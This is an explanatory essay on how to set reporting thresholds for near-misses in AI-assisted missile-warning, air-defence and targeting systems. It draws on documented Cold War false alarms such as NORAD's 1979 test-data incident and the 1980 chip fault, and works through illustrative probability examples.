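# Reporting thresholds for near-misses in AI systems used in military and critical alert settings

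## What is a near-miss, and where does AI enter the path from signal to action?

A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but caused little or none, because a safeguard or chance stopped it. Airlines, nuclear plant operators and armed forces collect reports of near-misses so they can fix weaknesses before they cause deaths. They need a reporting threshold, which is a rule for which events people must report. This rule is hard to write for AI systems that help detect attacks, identify targets or issue public warnings. These systems can get a signal wrong within seconds, the people relying on them may have only minutes to object, and an error that someone catches in time leaves no damage to investigate.

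In a hypothetical case, a classifier (software that sorts sensor detections into categories) labels a radar track as an incoming missile. The object is harmless, perhaps debris re-entering the atmosphere. An analyst checks a second sensor, finds nothing there, and rejects the label two minutes before her commander would have had to act. Nobody fires and no siren sounds. Does she have to report the false label?

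The software's error is a misreading, which is a wrong interpretation of a signal by a machine, a person, or the two together. It is also a false alarm, a warning of a threat that does not exist. The opposite error is a missed detection, in which the system fails to flag a real threat. The analyst prevented an unwarranted action, which here means any launch, shot, force movement, armed response or public warning that a misreading sets off. She and her second sensor were both barriers, which are human or technical checks that can stop a misreading from leading to such an action. If the second sensor had been out of service that night, the outage would have been a precursor, an event that removes one or more barriers and so makes an accident more likely, even if nothing follows. A precursor can occur without a misreading, which is one reason to keep the two terms separate.

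### From sensor to order

How close the invented case came to disaster depends on where the analyst worked in the path from signal to action. The American missile-warning system illustrates this path in some detail, although large parts of the system are secret. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the US military's term for the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a president receives warning of an attack and gives orders.

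The path begins with sensing. Infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, ground radars track the object itself, and aircraft fill gaps in coverage. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force has retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites as it prepares a new architecture.

In the next stage, detection, signal processing searches the data stream for signs of a launch or a ballistic trajectory. When a reading such as a heat signature exceeds a preset threshold, the system automatically generates an alert, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Classification then determines whether the object is a warhead, a decoy, a satellite launch or a piece of junk.

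Fusion combines the sources. The best-known US barrier at this stage is the rule that warning should rest on at least two independent kinds of sensor. Accounts differ on how strict the rule is. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert goes out only when two independent systems have detected the threat. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the same requirement but says that indications from one satellite system, the Space-Based Infrared System, might be enough to wake the president. If he is right, a misreading by a single system could reach the president before a second source confirmed or contradicted it.

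People assess a possible attack in a series of conferences over secure lines. The early conferences review the warning data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, a missile attack conference confirms the details and coordinates a response, and a final conference oversees the transmission of orders. A false alarm in 1979 did not reach the missile attack conference. Hays puts the warning time at as little as 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles. Only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons.

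The action stage also has barriers. Crews authenticate the order, two people must act together, and electronic locks on most weapons require a valid code. Hays notes that the designers of these locks meant them to slow the process down. These checks can show that an order is genuine but not that the warning behind it was true, and the crew has no radar track to compare the order with. The barriers that matter for a misreading are therefore those before the decision.

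The alert state is how ready forces are to act. When it is higher, fewer checks stand between warning and action, and there is less time for them to work. American forces grade their alert state on a scale called DEFCON, from 5 in peacetime to 1 when nuclear war is imminent or under way.

Other settings shorten or change the path. In air defence against a nearby threat, one crew in one room may classify, assess and decide. In a public warning service, the action is a siren or a phone message. Targeting support starts from a suspected target instead of a suspected attack, and a misreading there means mistaking an object or person for a legitimate target.

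### Which steps use AI

Computers have been part of this path since the 1950s. Hays traces automated filtering of radar returns back to the first ballistic missile radars, and by the 1970s the Defense Support Program was recognising missile plumes by their infrared signature without human help. "Automated" therefore covers much more than "AI", though officials and reporters often conflate the two.

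AI's clearest confirmed role is in targeting support. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to analyze surveillance data with AI, so that analysts could detect objects faster and pass them on to targeting staffs. AI therefore enters the path at the detection and classification steps.

Whether AI is already used in nuclear warning is much harder to establish. In January 2025 Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* described nuclear command and control as the one area still off-limits to the US military's experiments with AI. By July Saltini and colleagues thought it "highly likely" that integration was under way. They acknowledge that they inferred many of the roles they list, and much of their evidence concerns OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with the US nuclear-weapons establishment. This is weak support, because testing a language model on research problems in a laboratory is very different from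 letting it label radar tracks. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into these systems. Hays reported in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision nodes, though he also mentions Missile Defense Agency experiments using AI to tell missile trajectories apart in clutter.

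Part of this disagreement is about where nuclear command ends. Shanahan, a retired US general, thinks AI will almost certainly enter nuclear-adjacent systems such as intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and planning tools, whose output feeds into the information leaders receive. He worries that those leaders may not know AI had any part in it. A reporting rule that applies only to "AI errors" will miss any misreading whose origin the people acting on it cannot identify.

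Claims about warning software also tend to become more definite as others repeat them. Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge*, a Space Force statement on its AI plans, gives examples that "could include" an application to help missile-warning operators instantly identify the type of missile they are tracking. *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making* (Edwards, 2026), which covered the statement in March, omitted the "could". The original statement does not show that any warning unit has such a tool.

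Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes a Pentagon solicitation, with bids due in late September, for software that would combine video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence into "confidence-scored alerts". The software would have to produce these alerts within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The alerts would be used in workflows with an analyst in the loop, workflows supervised by a human, and fully automated ones. The solicitation suggests that the Pentagon does not yet have software that can do this.

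Plans for air defence centre on Golden Dome, the US programme for a shield against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, promised in April 2026 that it would be "layered, integrated, and automated" (Edwards, 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*). Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, quote him in September as saying that command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with increasing automation as the threat accelerates. They support the programme but ask who decides that the threat has accelerated. A general at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, wants a network that can detect and respond in milliseconds, according to a paraphrase in La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* (2026), which would leave no time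 for human assessment. The Army is taking a more gradual approach. According to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025), it is starting by listing the functions that operators perform at each terminal, and then the data that drive those functions.

A system with a human in the loop fires only after a person approves, while one with a human on the loop proceeds unless a person intervenes. A contractor who spoke to Defense One (2025) favoured the second arrangement for fire control and thought it could cut the people needed from a dozen to two. If the hypothetical analyst is distracted or unsure for two minutes, the system holds fire when she is in the loop but launches when she is on it, because only her rejection of the label would have stopped it.

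The evidence is thinnest for public warning. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that in Israel a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds with no human in the chain, under rules that the Home Front Command wrote in advance and rehearsed against thousands of launches. They cite no source for this, and the preset rules they describe don't require AI.

### The alarm threshold and the reporting threshold

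The alarm threshold is the setting at which a sensor or classifier raises an alarm. Engineers and commanders choose it in advance. The reporting threshold determines which events people must report afterwards. The two are easy to confuse because the alarm threshold determines how many events people have to consider for reporting.

Suppose that a classifier gives each track a score, higher the more it resembles a missile. Harmless tracks average 0 and real missiles average 3, and both spread around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so no cut-off separates them cleanly. If 10,000 harmless tracks pass in a year, the choice works out as follows (the inputs are invented, the arithmetic is standard):

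| Cut-off score for an alarm | Share of harmless tracks above it | False alarms per year | Share of real missiles missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.13% | about 13 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.3% | about 230 | 16% |
| 1 | 16% | about 1,590 | 2.3% |

With a lower cut-off, the system detects fainter missiles but also raises alarms for debris that looks like them. Nearly every alarm is false at any of these settings because real attacks are so rare.

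A better classifier eases the trade-off by moving the curves further apart. If real missiles averaged 4 instead of 3, a cut-off at 2 would miss 2.3% of them instead of 16%, with no more false alarms. This is roughly what advocates expect from AI. In the debate that Breaking Defense reported, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that an intercontinental missile takes at most half an hour to arrive, so every minute that software saves on classification leaves another minute for judgement. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that wrote its policy on autonomy in weapons, replied that nobody has training data for a nuclear war. Nor has anyone measured where the curves lie in a real crisis. Test launches provide data on real plumes and trajectories, but a mass attack under jamming may look different, and so may harmless activity during a tense week. A system could perform well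 for years in peacetime and then fail when conditions changed, after its operators had learned to trust it.

If units had to report every false alarm, lowering the cut-off from 3 to 1 would multiply the reports more than a hundredfold, although no one had come any closer to firing. A unit that disliked the paperwork could also raise its cut-off, which would reduce reports but increase missed detections. A count of alarms therefore mostly measures where the cut-off is set. A useful reporting threshold has to be based on what happened after the alarm, especially how close the misreading came to causing an unwarranted action.

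### Near in what sense?

"Near" has at least four meanings here, and they can give opposite answers about the same event.

People usually measure how close a near-miss came by time, and the analyst had two minutes. But two minutes may be most of the engagement for a crew facing a short-range missile, and only a small part of the half hour that an intercontinental missile allows. Distance works for aircraft, because anyone can check the gap between two airframes, and it would work for an interceptor that passed close to an airliner. It doesn't apply to a warning that someone cancelled before anything left the ground.

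On the warning path, the number of barriers left measures a near-miss better than the time left. If the analyst sat at the fusion step of the nuclear system, her commander, the conferences and the president all stood between her and a launch, even though little time remained. A different misreading could pass every check and be caught with twenty minutes to spare only because one officer happened to telephone the right radar site. That would be the nearer miss despite the extra time, because no barriers remained and only luck exposed the error.

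The last meaning is the conditional probability that the event would have ended in unwarranted action, given how far it had already gone. If three barriers each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, a fresh misreading has one chance in a thousand of getting through all three, and one that has already passed two has one chance in ten. This calculation depends heavily on the barriers being independent. If three officers all look at the same fused picture, an error in the fusion can mislead them together, and the true chance at the start may be far closer to one in ten than to one in a thousand. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, also raises the chance, and Shanahan expects it to be worst under the time pressure and ambiguity of a crisis.

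So probability is the meaning that matters most and the hardest to measure. An officer can get the remaining time from a log and the number of remaining checks from a procedure. Estimating how likely the analyst was to accept the label requires knowing how often analysts in her position accept wrong ones, and that takes records of cases in which nothing happened.

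## What did false alarms in missile-warning systems show?

Records of this kind survive for one short stretch of the Cold War. Twice in June 1980, displays in American command posts falsely showed Soviet missile attacks, and the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater to investigate. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained the failures and counted how often warning officers had conferred about a possible attack since the start of 1979, and how high in the chain of command each conference had reached. With these counts, false alarms can be graded by the response each one triggered, as a reporting threshold would require.

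### The ladder of conferences

Four command posts watched for missiles at the time: NORAD's in Colorado, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, its alternate site in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The warning satellites and one type of coastal radar sent their data to all four. All other sensors sent theirs only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results.

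When a sensor picked up something ambiguous, the duty officers held a missile display conference, which ended once NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. If he thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could direct first steps to help forces survive a strike. If the threat persisted, a missile attack conference would bring in the president. Hart and Goldwater give these counts:

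| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences dealt with things like infrared sources that resembled a rocket plume, or a sensor that someone had just repositioned. If each of the four threat assessment conferences began as one of the 147 possible threats, about one possible threat in 37 escalated to that level. No missile attack conference, the next level up, had ever taken place.

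The number of routine conferences, the lowest level, works like a count of alarms. It rose from about 129 a month in 1979 to about 360 a month in early 1980. The senators do not explain the rise, but they mention that choosing the satellites' alarm threshold was a continuing problem. The number of second-level conferences was much steadier. Over the eighteen months, a rule requiring a report on every display conference would have produced about seven reports a day, while a rule starting at the threat assessment conference would have produced four in total.

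The ladder also worked well as a record, because officers convened the conference to deal with the alarm and this left a trace without anyone having to decide afterwards whether to report a mistake. It also captured very different kinds of error. On 3 October 1979 a West Coast radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. On 15 March 1980 Soviet forces fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands as troop training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told the White House that the area one of them could hit included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had detected the launches correctly, but that missile's destination was misjudged. The other two conferences, in November 1979 and on 3 June 1980, followed errors inside NORAD's own computers.

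### The moon over Greenland and a test on live screens

The earliest of the well-known false alarms predates this ladder and has a much thinner record. On 5 October 1960, the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, and the warning system reported a missile attack. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* says the system reported dozens of missiles and, citing the Union of Concerned Scientists, that NORAD went to its maximum alert level. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified papers with a commentary, says only that people quickly understood the report to be false. Both may be right, but an alarm that sent a whole command to maximum alert would be a much nearer miss than one that a few officers dismissed at their desks. Neither account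 establishes who rejected the warning, on what ground, or what changed at the radar.

The alarm of 9 November 1979 is better documented, because the defence secretary, Harold Brown, had to explain it to President Carter. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation fed the live warning displays. NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon all saw a mass raid, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles supposedly under way. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false, and they began the procedures for a real one. The Pentagon command center convened a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

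Officers caught the error by comparing NORAD's picture with the raw sensor data. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979), a White House military aide, recommended passing Brown's full explanation to Carter. According to Brown, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within sixty seconds because the satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The conference declared the threat spurious in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's own assessment, but the two figures may have different end points.

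The public account was less accurate. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) summarizes a news report of the time, which quoted officials as saying the alert had not been urgent enough to notify top leaders. Reporters also heard that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, a story that still circulates. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion, and the U.S. Space Force describes a scheduled test of new warning software that was meant to run on an off-line backup system. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported to the Air Force chief of staff after four months of work by a review board, which he compared to an aircraft accident investigation board. The board could not reproduce the failure, and Hartinger left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The inquiry therefore never established the operator error described in the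 tape story.

After the false alarm, NORAD built a separate test facility away from the live system, at a cost of $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress. NORAD officials had already seen the danger and asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of money. Every test on the live system was a precursor to a false alarm because it removed the barrier between simulated and real data, and people at NORAD knew this. A rule that required reports only after a false alarm would have left all of those tests except the last unreported.

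### A chip that failed three times

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. Each message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a circuit in the equipment that assembled these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

The fault first appeared on 28 May 1980, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody took any alert action, and NORAD began a technical investigation. The date comes from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo Brown wrote to Carter ten days later.

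At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon 200. SAC's officers phoned NORAD, where nobody saw any launch. Within two minutes of the first display, SAC still had its bomber and tanker crews run to their aircraft and start the engines so they could escape if the attack was real. Twelve minutes in, false missiles also appeared on the Pentagon's display. The duty officer there called a missile display conference, and soon his screen showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. He then raised the conference to a threat assessment. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off because such a conference had convened, although NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first display.

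Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They gave three reasons: no sensor had detected anything, the numbers didn't follow a pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers. If the fault had put the same plausible numbers on every screen, the officers would have had only the lack of sensor detections to go on.

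NORAD installed software to detect any repeat of the error, then ran the system in the same configuration as on 3 June to find the faulty part. On the afternoon of 6 June the error came back, the new software did not identify it immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The senators describe this as a successful reproduction of the fault, which would mean that the crews were responding to a test without knowing it. Brown, writing the next day, called it a recurrence that the corrective measure had failed to prevent.

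Most of the changes after June were safeguards against bad messages. NORAD added software that checked each outgoing message against its input, and a display of what it was sending to the other posts, which it previously could not see. It also replaced the blank attack warnings with ordinary line-check messages. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD talking paper, also records a new rule that SAC would ready its forces in response to a NORAD display only if NORAD expressed at least medium confidence in it or data directly from the sensors supported it.

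GAO's 1981 audit separated errors that NORAD could have prevented from errors that no design would eliminate. It put the November and June failures in the first group and blamed faulty procedures and missing software checks. The second group included the October and March errors, in which sensors misjudged objects or launches. GAO expected such errors to continue because no system could cover every exception. The audit also found that the computers behind the displays were five years late. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had made NORAD use standard machines that were unsuited to real-time work, and NORAD had put off 49 warning requirements because the machines lacked capacity. Hart and Goldwater had criticised slow procurement rules for leaving the warning system with obsolete equipment, but GAO found no evidence that those rules had caused the delays or the false alarms.

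Newspapers blamed the June 1980 false alarms on a 46-cent chip. Engineers from Ford Aerospace also concluded that the chip was the cause, though Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in July that NORAD could not get it to fail again. The chip's error was dangerous because NORAD's line checks used a message format in which a changed digit could produce a valid attack warning. If investigators had reported only the failed component, NORAD would have replaced the chip and left the message format as it was.

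### The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian alarm of 1995

In September 1983 Soviet warning satellites reported five missiles on their way from the United States. The usual explanation is that the sensors registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported it to his superiors as a malfunction, and no movement of Soviet forces is known to have followed. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) quotes his reasoning that people who start a war "don't start it with only five missiles."

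Petrov's reasoning was sound, but it depended on the small number of missiles reported. If the satellites had reported 2,020 missiles, as SAC's display did in May 1980, the same reasoning would have suggested that the attack was real. The safeguard against escalation was one man's idea of how a nuclear war would begin, and another officer on the same shift might have had a different one. The account also relies heavily on Petrov's own recollections, which became public years later, whereas the American cases are documented by memos written within days and two outside inquiries. Little comparable Soviet material has become public, and what the Soviet command changed afterwards is largely unknown.

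On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a large research rocket, launched off the coast of Norway, that resembled the start of an American attack. By most accounts, Norway had announced the launch in advance but the notice had not reached the radar crews, and the alarm ended once the rocket was clearly heading away from Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that the launch had prompted him to activate his mobile nuclear command system. If so, this alarm went further than any on the American list, because it reached the person who could order a launch. An equivalent event in the United States would have led to the first missile attack conference. However, most of the evidence is Yeltsin's own public account, and he may have wanted to show that his forces were alert.

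Two famous alarms are known from one side, and 147 possible threats in eighteen months from the other. This difference reflects what each state has released, so it does not indicate which side's warning system made more mistakes.

### What the ladder could miss

A scale based on levels of conference does not record an alarm that a single officer dismisses. If an officer at SAC had made Petrov's decision and told nobody, it would not have appeared in the American table. The table also omits the six-second false alarm of 28 May 1980, although the same circuit caused two more in the following nine days that sent bomber crews to their aircraft. The public did not learn of the first failure until the papers in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) came out. Although it drew the smallest response of the series, it gave NORAD the best chance to prevent the other false alarms.

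Before June 1980, nobody had kept records of errors in NORAD's messages. Its spokesmen could only give Hart and Goldwater an estimate that computers or communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year. The ladder started with what the sensors detected, so an error that arose further along the path entered it only if someone convened a conference.

The conference levels also did not track what the forces did. On 3 June, SAC's crews were starting engines about ten minutes before any conference met. They started engines again on 6 June, although the event stayed at the lowest conference level. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from that day, states that no threat assessment conference was held, and Budura's chronology agrees. GAO lists one for 6 June, so it counts five such conferences while the senators count four.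 Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, added that a few Soviet test launches also led SAC to alert crews or start engines. The conference counts don't show how often that happened.

Duty officers' discretion could lower or raise the level at which a false alarm was handled. Early on 3 October 1979, a radar reported with high confidence that a missile would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, wrote later that day that the Pentagon duty officer "technically" should have called a NUCFLASH conference, which would have brought in the defence secretary and the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) lists this as a separate kind of conference, but the senators' three-step account omits it. The officer considered calling one but held back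 because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. He was right to doubt the missile, but his doubt meant that the alarm was recorded at a lower level than the procedure required. On 3 June 1980, by contrast, the duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident, when every post already believed the data were false.

The counts also cover a short period. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) describes a seven-minute threat assessment conference on 21 June 1978, set off by a computer error in a radar system called PARCS, and calls it the third that year. Three in less than six months is a higher rate than the four in eighteen months that the Senate recorded. A few weeks before the October 1979 alarm, the same radar system had reported a falling space object with high confidence, but the Senate's list does not include a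 threat assessment conference for that event. Later figures would be hard to compare with any of these because the Joint Chiefs redefined the conferences after June 1980.

The highest level of conference reached is a good trigger for a report, but it can't be the only one. Any movement of forces should trigger a report on its own, whatever the officers were discussing at the time. So should a technical fault that shows a false attack on a commander's screen, even if it lasts six seconds and nobody reacts.

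### How close did they come?

Hart and Goldwater insisted that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. People had assessed the data correctly, and starting the bombers' engines was a precaution, with many more decisions required before an attack. A commentary at Warrior Maven, a defence website, draws on their report to call the near-miss claims "greatly exaggerated" and stresses that no missile attack conference had ever met. Brown told Carter that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information.

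Other official judgements were more alarming. GAO wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and GAO (1985) testified that forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These statements do not strictly contradict the senators, because an event can be close to causing a crisis with Moscow or a premature reaction by some part of the forces while remaining far from causing a nuclear launch. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, did protest to Carter about the November alarm.

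Sources disagree about basic facts of the November 1979 false alarm. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces were on full alert, while Gulf News, citing The New York Times, reports that missile bases were on low-level alert. Brown reported to Carter that no nuclear forces took increased alert measures. He had access to the military's own records and wrote within two weeks, but he also had reason to reassure. Sources also disagree about how the display looked. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, holds that the signs of an all-out attack were unmistakable to operators, whereas Brown reports that officers noticed inconsistencies within a minute. Both could be true of different rooms, because the officers who first saw the anomalies were at SAC and the Pentagon.

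Sources disagree about which false alarm produced the most alarming story. Robert Gates, a former CIA director and defence secretary, recounts in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back. He was a minute from phoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to 9 November 1979, and UPI (2019) also puts that day's alarm at 3 a.m. But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the November alarm shortly before nine in the morning, and Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, since SAC's first false display that night came at 2:26. Gates's explanation, that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer, fits November. On either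 date, the level of warning conference convened does not show how close the president came to being called.

The absence of any missile attack conference is also weaker evidence than it seems. Four threat assessment conferences without an escalation are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a chance of escalation as high as 53 per cent each time. Adding the three from early 1978 lowers that limit to about 35 per cent. These calculations treat the conferences as alike and independent, which they were not. The real chance was probably far lower, judging by the detailed testimony about how quickly officers recognised each alarm as false, but the count alone can't establish that.

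Even that testimony covers only the conditions at the time. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thinks the same officers might have been jumpier and launched the bombers, or worse, if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious confrontation with Moscow. He also thinks that defence officials blamed cheap chips and careless operators to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the command system badly. Bruce Blair, another critic of the system, adds that war plans from the late 1970s included an option to launch while an attack was still under way, which weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation. None of the four threat assessment conferences took place during a direct military confrontation between the two powers, so the counts don't show how officers would have acted in one. The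 false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis are more relevant, but they stayed almost unknown for many years.

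## Why is the same misreading more dangerous when forces are on alert?

During the Cuban missile crisis, an intruder alarm at one American base nearly sent nuclear-armed fighters into the air from another. Around midnight on 25 October 1962, a guard at the air base in Duluth, Minnesota, reportedly shot at a figure climbing the fence, and an alarm went out to other bases. In *How One Black Bear Almost Set Off World War III*, a popular retelling, the guard realises that the intruder was probably a black bear. Sagan explains in Racket's *The Duluth Minnesota Bear That Could’ve Started Nuclear War* that a wiring mistake at Volk Field in Wisconsin sounded the klaxon for a Soviet attack instead of the sabotage alarm. The interceptors had one pilot each, so nobody else on board could object to using the nuclear weapon. According to Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), an officer stopped the aircraft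 by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

Strategic Air Command was at DEFCON 2 that night, one step below nuclear war. An alert like this makes a misreading more dangerous because it leads people to expect an attack, leaves less time to check the warning, and removes barriers to acting on it.

### Expectation

Sagan writes that commanders had told the Volk Field pilots there would be no practice drills during the alert. When the klaxon sounded, the pilots therefore ruled out a drill, the most common innocent explanation, and believed that a war was starting.

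Bayes' rule shows how much expectation matters. The odds of an attack after an alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by how many times more likely the alarm is during an attack than without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alarm is 1,000 times more likely during an attack, and that a second sensor then detects nothing, which is 100 times more likely if there is no attack.

| Situation | Chance of attack before the alarm | After the alarm | After the second sensor shows nothing |
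| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 0.1% | about 0.001% |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | about 50% | about 1% |

The officer in the crisis is reasoning correctly. Half of the crisis alarms in this example are real, so each is less likely to be false than a peacetime alarm. The false ones are more dangerous because people have better reason to believe them. Even after the second sensor has shown nothing, the chance of attack in the crisis is ten times what it is in peacetime before the officer has checked anything.

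The weak point is the starting estimate of how likely an attack is, because nobody has a record of nuclear attacks from which to calculate it. If a tense staff assumes one in a thousand when the truth is one in ten thousand, they will respond to the alarm as if the chance of an attack were 50% when it is about 9%, and nothing on the display would reveal the mistake.

Commanders on alert also have a reason to lower the alarm threshold, because missing a real missile now seems the more likely error. A lower threshold makes each alarm weaker evidence of a missile. In the earlier classifier example, a missile is about 370 times more likely than a harmless track to trigger an alarm when the threshold is 3. When the threshold is 2, it is only about 37 times more likely, but the crew may see the same symbol on the screen.

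### Less time and fewer checks

On 28 October 1962, a radar station at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba would hit near Tampa, Florida, within minutes. Nothing exploded at the predicted time. By Sagan's account, operators became confused when a satellite came over the horizon while they were running a test tape that simulated such a launch. Overlapping radars that could have shown that the report was wrong were not operating. The unit that normally told radar crews about passing satellites had been busy with other work because of the crisis, so the alert had removed a safeguard against this error.

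The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* identifies the radar behind the October 1979 false alarm as the one at Mount Hebo, Oregon. Its misreading resembled Moorestown's, but there was no superpower confrontation at the time. In both cases, the predicted moment of impact passed, which helped show that the alarm was false. A commander who had to act before impact could not have used that check.

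Armed forces on alert accept fewer checks because forces that respond slowly may not survive. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a fact sheet, explains that American leaders kept bombers in the air for fear that an attack would destroy them on the ground. This practice led to accidents in which crews dropped bombs by mistake and armed aircraft crashed. Most militaries also let lower levels of command approve attacks on hostile targets when the threat is high, according to the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), a report by a team of officials who had access to classified intelligence.

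Being on alert can also reduce the pressure to act. A president whose bombers are already airborne does not have to launch missiles on a doubtful warning to avoid losing all the country's forces, and a crisis brings to their desks senior officers who would otherwise be asleep. This argument is reasonable for bombers, which can turn back, but much weaker for an air defence crew who believe a missile is aimed at their own ship.

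### When both sides are on alert

Paul Bracken, a political scientist, argued in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) that American and Soviet warning systems had become coupled. Each side's sensors watched the other's forces, so a precaution by one side became a warning to the other. He compared the danger to the mobilisations of 1914, when each army's preparations gave its neighbours a reason to prepare. Blair, in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), put more weight on the weakness of command networks. Each side feared that a first strike would cut off its leaders before they could order retaliation, which pushed both towards launching on warning, within minutes.

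Coupling means that a false alarm on one side can lead the other to detect real military activity. Suppose a false alarm leads one state to start its bombers' engines, and its rival correctly detects this. The rival had put the chance of attack at one in a thousand. Such activity is ten times more likely if an attack is coming than if it isn't, so the rival's estimate rises to about 1%. If its own sensors then produce the false alarm from the earlier example, the estimate reaches 91% instead of 50%. These numbers are also invented, and they assume that the two pieces of evidence are independent, which would be wrong if both came from the same original error.

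Nobody has documented a full cycle of this kind ending in a launch. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 set American crews and aircraft in motion, but the public record doesn't show Soviet forces going on alert in reply. But those alarms happened outside a direct confrontation, and Bracken and Blair worried mainly about what would happen during one.

### Do organisations learn from these events?

Sagan used the 1962 cases in a dispute about whether organisations can run dangerous technology safely. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at Berkeley, had studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity networks. They found that some organisations had very few serious accidents because leaders put safety first, built in backups, trained constantly and learned from small errors. This work became known as high-reliability theory. Charles Perrow had taken the opposite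 view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that some accidents are inevitable where parts interact in complex ways and a failure spreads quickly, and that extra safety devices can add to the complexity.

Sagan found that American nuclear forces had a long series of near-misses and learned poorly from them, even though their record of no accidental detonations or accidental wars had looked like strong evidence for the optimists. Units had reason to hide errors that would bring blame, and secrecy kept the details from people who could have used them. Officials tended to treat an alarm that ended well as proof that the safeguards worked. The test tape at Moorestown supports his view, because seventeen years later simulated attack data again reached people who took it for real, this time at NORAD.

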